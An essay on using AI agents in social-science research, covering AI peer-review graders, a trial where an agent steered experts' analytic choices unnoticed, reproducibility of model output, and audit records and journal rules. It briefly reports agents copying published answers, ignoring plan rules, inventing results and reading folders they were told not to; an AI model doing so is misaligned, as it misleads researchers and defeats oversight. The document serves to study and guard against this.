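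Agreement with human experts is some evidence that a grader measures something useful. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors both usually preferred AI-written reviews of papers to those by well-paid experts. But people can favour fluent writing too, so their agreement doesn't show that the reviews caught the faults that mattered. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one AI reviewer of papers can't be trusted on its own, and adds reviewers that can also see the files behind each paper.

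An AI grader can apply the same criteria to thousands of papers, so it is useful for comparing how clearly the papers explain their methods or how many checks they report. Measuring whether the papers are correct would also require their data and code, and a test of how often the grader catches planted errors.

### Who makes the analytic decisions

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how far an agent can influence a researcher's choice between defensible analyses. They asked 50 professionals trained in causal inference to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, using Claude Code. Each participant faced four analytic decisions and then made a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

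| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Comparison | Productivity levels, with adjustments | Differences in change over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Extend it |

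For every decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytic decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already chosen an option were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them.

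The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% figure is imprecise because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. It does suggest that a researcher can make the final decision independently and still reach the conclusion that the agent's earlier advice made likely.

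More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of the decisions accurately but usually left out where their reasons had come from. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully show how it influenced them.

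Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and some participants may have found its arguments convincing. A persuasive human colleague might have had a similar effect, but one colleague does not advise thousands of research teams. Suppose two analysts use agents with the same preferences, and each follows the agent 86% of the time on four independent decisions. They will agree on all four about 33% of the time, compared with 6% if they chose at random. Their agreement, like agreement between repeated runs of one model, would be weaker evidence than it looks.

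The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. This comparison is less certain than the main result because the study randomised what the agent favoured, not who had one.

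Anthropic was studying its own product in this trial, and the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is a minor concern because the effect was so large (86% against 50%). It is less certain whether people would defer as much on their own research, where they know the subject and will have to defend the result.

### Whether people notice errors and keep checking

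Neither trial of analytic work directly measured how often people notice an AI's mistakes. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues counted errors in the original authors' code, and Herdağdelen and colleagues had their agent argue for defensible options. A more direct trial could give half of the researchers an agent that treats Greenwich timestamps as local time and count how many notice the mistake.

A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), had 20 professionals think aloud while using the same agent on a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegation caused the invalid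 solutions.

Delegation may also make people worse at checking. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software developers did a coding task with or without AI. Those with AI scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations. The exception is weaker evidence than the overall result, because the developers chose how to use the AI.

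Reading everything an agent produces may be impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 scientists by OpenAI and university researchers, found that the scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests. That figure includes requests for clarification and revision as well as checks, but excludes any checking outside the chat.

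Software companies provide more evidence on whether faster work leads to less checking. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using AI agents. Code reviews became quicker, less detailed and more lenient, but they changed in the same way in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. Developers who worked with agents tested their code slightly more.

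Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI agents made code review slower. Reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back, which kept some of the extra code from becoming finished software and limited how much people could gain from working faster. Many research projects have no such limit. In Eisty's survey of researchers who program with AI, review by a second person was rare.

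## What an AI-run analysis needs in order to be reproducible

A reader can check an AI-run analysis by rerunning the agent's code, or by giving the agent the same question again and seeing whether it produces the same analysis. These two tests need different records and have different standards of success, though people often treat them as one.

Rerunning the code tests reproducibility in the ordinary sense. If an agent analysed the night-poster data and left its script, the script should return a gap of exactly 3 points on any suitable computer, even after the model has been shut down. Rerunning the agent is more like asking another analyst to study the same data. The agent may exclude more automated accounts this time and get 2.2 points, and both analyses may be defensible. Readers can only expect its new answers to fall in the same range as the old ones.

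The distinction is less clear when a language model also creates the data, for instance by scoring each post for anger. Repeating the analysis from the raw posts then requires running the model again. In *Reproducibility in an AI World*, Lars Vilhuber, the data editor of the American Economic Association (AEA), advises researchers to preserve both the model they tuned and the data it produced. With the saved scores, anyone can rerun the rest of the analysis, even if nobody can repeat the scoring.

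### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score z for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. The probability of drawing token i is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose an agent is about to write either "drop" or "fill in" for survey respondents with missing incomes, and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 60% and 40%. At 0.5 they become 69% and 31%. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

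Small chances of a different choice add up over an analysis. Balaji and colleagues found about 18 decisions in a typical analysis of the red-card data. If a second run had a 95% chance of repeating each one, it would repeat all 18 only 40% of the time.

A language model's output can vary even with the temperature set to zero. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of variation, including unannounced model updates and numerical rounding. Because of rounding, a computer can get different totals by adding the same numbers in a different order. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and therefore the text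 that follows. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) lists the size of the batches in which a server processes users' requests as another cause of differing output.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* examined 480 attempts at one analysis of government appointments in a Canadian province. Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, sometimes even at temperature zero. The differences mostly came from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records with the same date or treated missing values. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

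### When a company retires a model

A closed model runs only on its owner's computers, and the owner can change or retire it. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model. The political scientists Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling discussed what this means for research in *Replication for Language Models* (2024). They focused on labelling texts, which researchers used to pay people to do. Researchers can't recruit exactly the same crowd of workers twice, and they can't regenerate a closed model's exact output either. But different crowds give similar labels on average. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling argue that a closed model is more fragile than a crowd because its labels depend on a single product that its owner may change or withdraw.

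Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, describe a study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same models the same tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to change later estimates and their statistical significance. Labels from an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less than those from human workers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several pools might also have disagreed. Their criticism of the comparison is reasonable, but researchers still can't rerun an analysis with a model that no longer exists.

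Downloadable weights are not enough to make an analysis reproducible if someone else runs the model. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation was between requests handled by the same hosting company. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero, the labels never changed.

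Replacing a retired model with a newer one can change a finding. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, asked three leading models to rate how exposed the same occupations are to AI. The average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. In a later analysis of American counties, switching models changed a significant negative estimate to a non-significant positive one.

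Retiring a model does not affect code that an agent has already written, but researchers can no longer rerun the agent. They therefore need to measure the spread of its answers, and the selection multiplier λ, while the model is still available. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a rerun succeeds if its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. This is sensible for a stable model but too generous for an erratic one. If 20 runs average −0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.010, the margin runs from −0.028 to 0.012, so a rerun could find an effect in the opposite direction and still succeed. A stable model can also be inaccurate. Three runs of Google's Gemma 4 on political advertisements scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, where a perfect score is 1.

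### Clean code and traceable numbers

During a session, an agent may install a package, edit a data file by hand or create a variable that no script contains. Its analysis then works only in that session. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, describes a fault that is harder to notice, in which the agent changes the script for step 2 of a project after step 8 has used step 2's output. Both scripts still run, but the result of step 8 is out of date.

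The agent can expose both faults by deleting all its output and rerunning everything from the raw data in an empty container, with one command. That command should not call a language model. The AEA Data Editor's *AEA Replication Package Preparation*, a pilot set of instructions for AI assistants, covers most of this process. The assistant helps the author create one main file, remove folder names specific to the author's computer, pin the package versions and save every table and figure to its own file. The author then runs the code on a public website that issues a certified copy, which the data editor does not need to rerun.

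A clean run would still reproduce the Greenwich error. A test can catch it if it is written to check that a January post from California with a Greenwich time of 08:30 comes out as 00:30 local time. Barnes also recommends testing the tests by breaking the code on purpose and checking that a test fails. Here, the agent would delete the line that converts the time. This check matters most when the same agent wrote both the code and its tests.

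Every number in the report also needs a link to the output file it came from, as in the alphaXiv ledger. Without that link, an agent can invent a result or copy it from an article. Numbers in running text are easy to overlook because they aren't in a table. In a checklist, the AEA Data Editor asks for the code that produces those numbers too.

### Decisions, rules and transcripts

A decision record prevents silent decisions if someone checks it against the code. As with articles, the checker has to start from the code to find decisions the record omits. If a language model does the checking, variation in its answers between runs becomes a problem. Balaji and colleagues' software fixes the wording of every prompt and stores each answer, so a rerun from the stored answers gives an identical result, although those answers can still be wrong.

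Researchers need to fix the estimand and the verdict rule before the agent sees any results. If the estimand isn't fixed, one agent can report that trading volume rose and another that it fell. Without a verdict rule, an agent can call a hypothesis supported or unsupported on nearly the same estimates. A short program should apply the rule, because Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents did not always follow a rule in their plan.

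The transcript shows what the user did, such as asking for one subgroup after another until a result was significant. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) proposes recording the time, exact model version, prompts, commands, outputs and changed files for every turn. The histories that coding agents save automatically rarely contain all of this. The model also receives more than the user's messages, because the agent program adds instructions and sometimes memories of earlier sessions. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records the complete text sent to the model before each reply. It also records which model the researcher requested and which one the provider reports having used. Barnes adds a log of every file change, since researchers sometimes edit files themselves.

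### Hidden answers, repeated runs and an outside audit

An agent that checks a published result should not have access to the published numbers until it has saved its own, because Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents sometimes copied them. Telling the agent not to look is weak protection. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a research agent was told not to read the folders from earlier runs, but the computer's settings did not block access to them. Keeping the answers on another machine would prevent the agent from reading them.

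Repeating the analysis reduces the risk of relying on one lucky or unlucky run. The researcher should decide on the number of runs in advance and report every run, including failures. The same analytical choices may recur across runs of one model, so some runs should use a model from another company.

The auditor should be someone who did not do the analysis and gains nothing from its result. An AI auditor with the full transcript, like the one Bertran and colleagues used, can look for invented results, but a person who knows the subject still has to judge the causal assumptions.

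### A record of one run on the immigration question

Suppose an agent tests whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the data that Breznau and colleagues gave to 73 human teams. The table shows the record the agent should leave. The results and file names are invented.

| Field | What the record contains | How a stranger checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Five survey waves and the immigration figures, with a fingerprint of each file | Recalculate the fingerprints |
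| Estimand | Change in average support for the six policies, in standard deviations, when a country's immigrant share rises by 1 point | Confirm that the main regression estimates this |
| Verdict rule | Support if the whole 95% confidence interval is below zero; failing that, reject if it is all above −0.02; otherwise inconclusive | Compare the plan's public deposit date with the first regression in the transcript |
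| Agent | Agent program, model requested, model reported, settings, web access off, memory off | Look for a mismatch between the two model names |
| Transcript | Every prompt, command and output, including 14 regressions | Count the regressions and compare the total with the report |
| Decisions | Entry 7: an income of 999,996 in 1996 means "missing", so drop the respondent; reason; line 48 of the cleaning script | Read line 48, then look for choices in the code that have no entry |
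| Code | One main file and a container | Run it in an empty folder with no internet connection |
| Main result | −0.008, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.005; row 1 of the results file | Compare with row 1 after the new run |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | Apply the verdict rule by hand |
| Repeats | Estimates and verdicts from 20 more runs | Run the agent a few more times, if the model still exists |
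| Audit | The auditor's name, objections and the replies | Follow one objection through to the corrected code |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one digit in the file changes the string, so someone outside the project can compare strings to check in seconds whether they have the same data.

The stranger can then check the conclusion without knowing regression. The interval includes zero, so the result does not support the hypothesis. It also extends below −0.02, so the rule does not allow rejecting the hypothesis either. If the report's abstract said that immigration has no effect, the stranger would know that the abstract claimed more than the agreed rule allows.

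*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes a real record much like this one. The agent saved its plans before running the experiments that used them, could add entries to the record but not rewrite them, and labeled each exploratory claim. It also left one command that regenerates the reported numbers without any AI.

Even a complete record would leave two questions open. The first is whether a recession might have changed both immigration and public opinion. The analysis compares each country with itself over time, but no file can rule that out. The second is whether the user deleted earlier runs with less welcome results, which perhaps only the AI company's account logs could show.

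### Does preregistration work?

The evidence that preregistration changes results is strong but mostly indirect. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of heart treatments funded by an American health institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later, after registration of the main outcome became standard. Medicine also changed in other ways over those years. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary articles with registered reports, which journals accept or reject before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Part of that gap comes from the journals' promise to publish whatever the result, rather than from preregistration itself.

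How detailed the analysis plan is seems to matter more than whether the study is registered. Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and colleagues studied nearly 16,000 test results from randomised trials in economics. Registered trials showed about as much sign of p-hacking as unregistered ones, but those with a complete analysis plan showed less. Many plans are incomplete, though. Most of those behind the recent *Psychological Science* articles left out data cleaning, and most of the studies departed from their plans.

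Some departures from a plan are improvements. For example, a researcher may discover only after opening the file that 999,996 means a missing income. An agent can find such codes before the plan is fixed if the researcher gives it the real survey answers but shuffles the immigration figures among countries and years. The shuffling hides whether immigration goes with higher or lower support while the agent cleans the data and writes the complete analysis. The researcher then deposits the analysis code as the plan, restores the real figures and runs the code once. If the agent later changes the analysis, the report gives both results.

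This would not stop a model from remembering published findings on a famous question. Also, when the data already exist, a deposit date shows when someone filed the plan but not whether they had already tried the analysis. A stronger arrangement would be for a data archive to release a survey wave only after receiving the plan.

### What journals require

Journals mostly keep their rules on AI use separate from their rules on replication packages. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) published detailed disclosure rules in April 2026. Authors had to report which tasks they used AI for, who reviewed the output, and the exact tool and version, not just "ChatGPT" (Reiter and Berinsky 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*). The journal revised its policy again in August and acknowledged that grey areas remain (AJPS 2026). Under the policy, it can reject a paper if the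 authors fail to disclose AI use.

Other journals ask for less. The American Economic Review asks authors for a brief description at submission if they used AI to prepare the manuscript, and holds them solely accountable for the output. The European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) allows AI coding assistance in its journals but says this assistance must not replace the authors' judgement.

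The rules on replication packages cover much of what AI-written code needs, even where they don't mention AI. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, updated in February 2026, requires all the programs that turn raw data into results and a guide linking each program to the tables and figures it produces. The *American Political Science Review*, in *Research transparency*, also asks for raw data where possible and for important calculations that don't appear in a table. Political Analysis (2025) has its own team reproduce the results before it formally accepts an article.

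Neither the April rules at AJPS nor the AEA's data policy requires authors to provide a transcript, the prompts given to an agent or the number of runs. An author could therefore comply with both and still publish only the best of 20 runs. Coqueret and colleagues, including Vilhuber, have proposed a reporting standard for research that uses language models to generate data.

### Cost, confidentiality and rules met only on paper

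At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 20 repeats cost about $34 in computing. The main constraint is human time. Barnes estimates that in minutes an agent can write thousands of lines that take a person days or weeks to verify. Demanding a full audit of every exploratory analysis would therefore be wasteful, and a full audit makes most sense for results that other people will act on. To show readers how much checking a project has had, Barnes proposes a scale with six levels, from results that a person has verified to a public archive with independent confirmations. The scale measures how well researchers controlled the AI, not whether the findings are true.

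Confidential data are a harder problem, because a transcript may contain rows of data that the agent printed while it worked. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* advises researchers to ask early on whether they may send the data to a model at all. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a team that ran models on private grant records inside its university's cloud environment. The team published the code, prompts and settings but said plainly that others could not reproduce the analysis.

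When data must stay secret, a trusted outsider can check more than the public can. The AEA asks authors whether they can give its data editor or another checker private access to the data, and it still requires the cleaning code. Authors could also publish artificial data with the same columns so that readers can at least confirm that the code runs. The full transcript would stay in the secure environment, where an auditor could compare it with an edited public version.

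Nobody will read every transcript in full, but a program can check the fingerprints and match the numbers to their files. A person can then read a sample of the decisions. If 20 of 200 entries are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are wrong, the chance is 19%, so the entries that most affect the result need a separate check. Balaji and colleagues have their software list the worst cases first and keep the list short, because long explanations are harder to verify.

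The most serious objection is that authors, or their agents, can appear to follow the rules without doing so. An agent can write the plan after finishing the analysis, or invent a good reason for each line of code. Some safeguards depend on trust in the authors. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) fingerprinted its plans before data collection but kept them in the project's own files, and acknowledges that only those records prove the order. A public registry would fix that. Disclosure of AI use is harder to enforce. *AJPS AI Policy* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2025) explained, when the journal first adopted its rules, that editors favoured disclosure partly because they had no reliable way to detect AI use. Random audits would help if authors don't know in advance which files the auditor will open.

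### Which requirements researchers have tested

Data editors routinely run code in a clean environment, so this practice has the longest track record. Alizadeh and colleagues directly tested withholding the published answers, but on only ten tasks where copying could be detected. Many experiments confirm that a single run can give a misleading result.

The evidence for ledgers, decision records and AI auditors is partial. The alphaXiv ledger mostly covered studies of language models rather than of people, and neither AI auditors nor the software that looks for silent decisions is fully reliable.

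Public transcripts, tests of the tests and plans written on shuffled data are still proposals in AI-run social science. To compare their value, researchers could take 100 AI-run analyses, plant a fault such as the Greenwich error in half of them, and randomly give reviewers either the article and code or the full record. Counting each group's detected faults, false alarms and hours of work would show which parts of the record are worth requiring.
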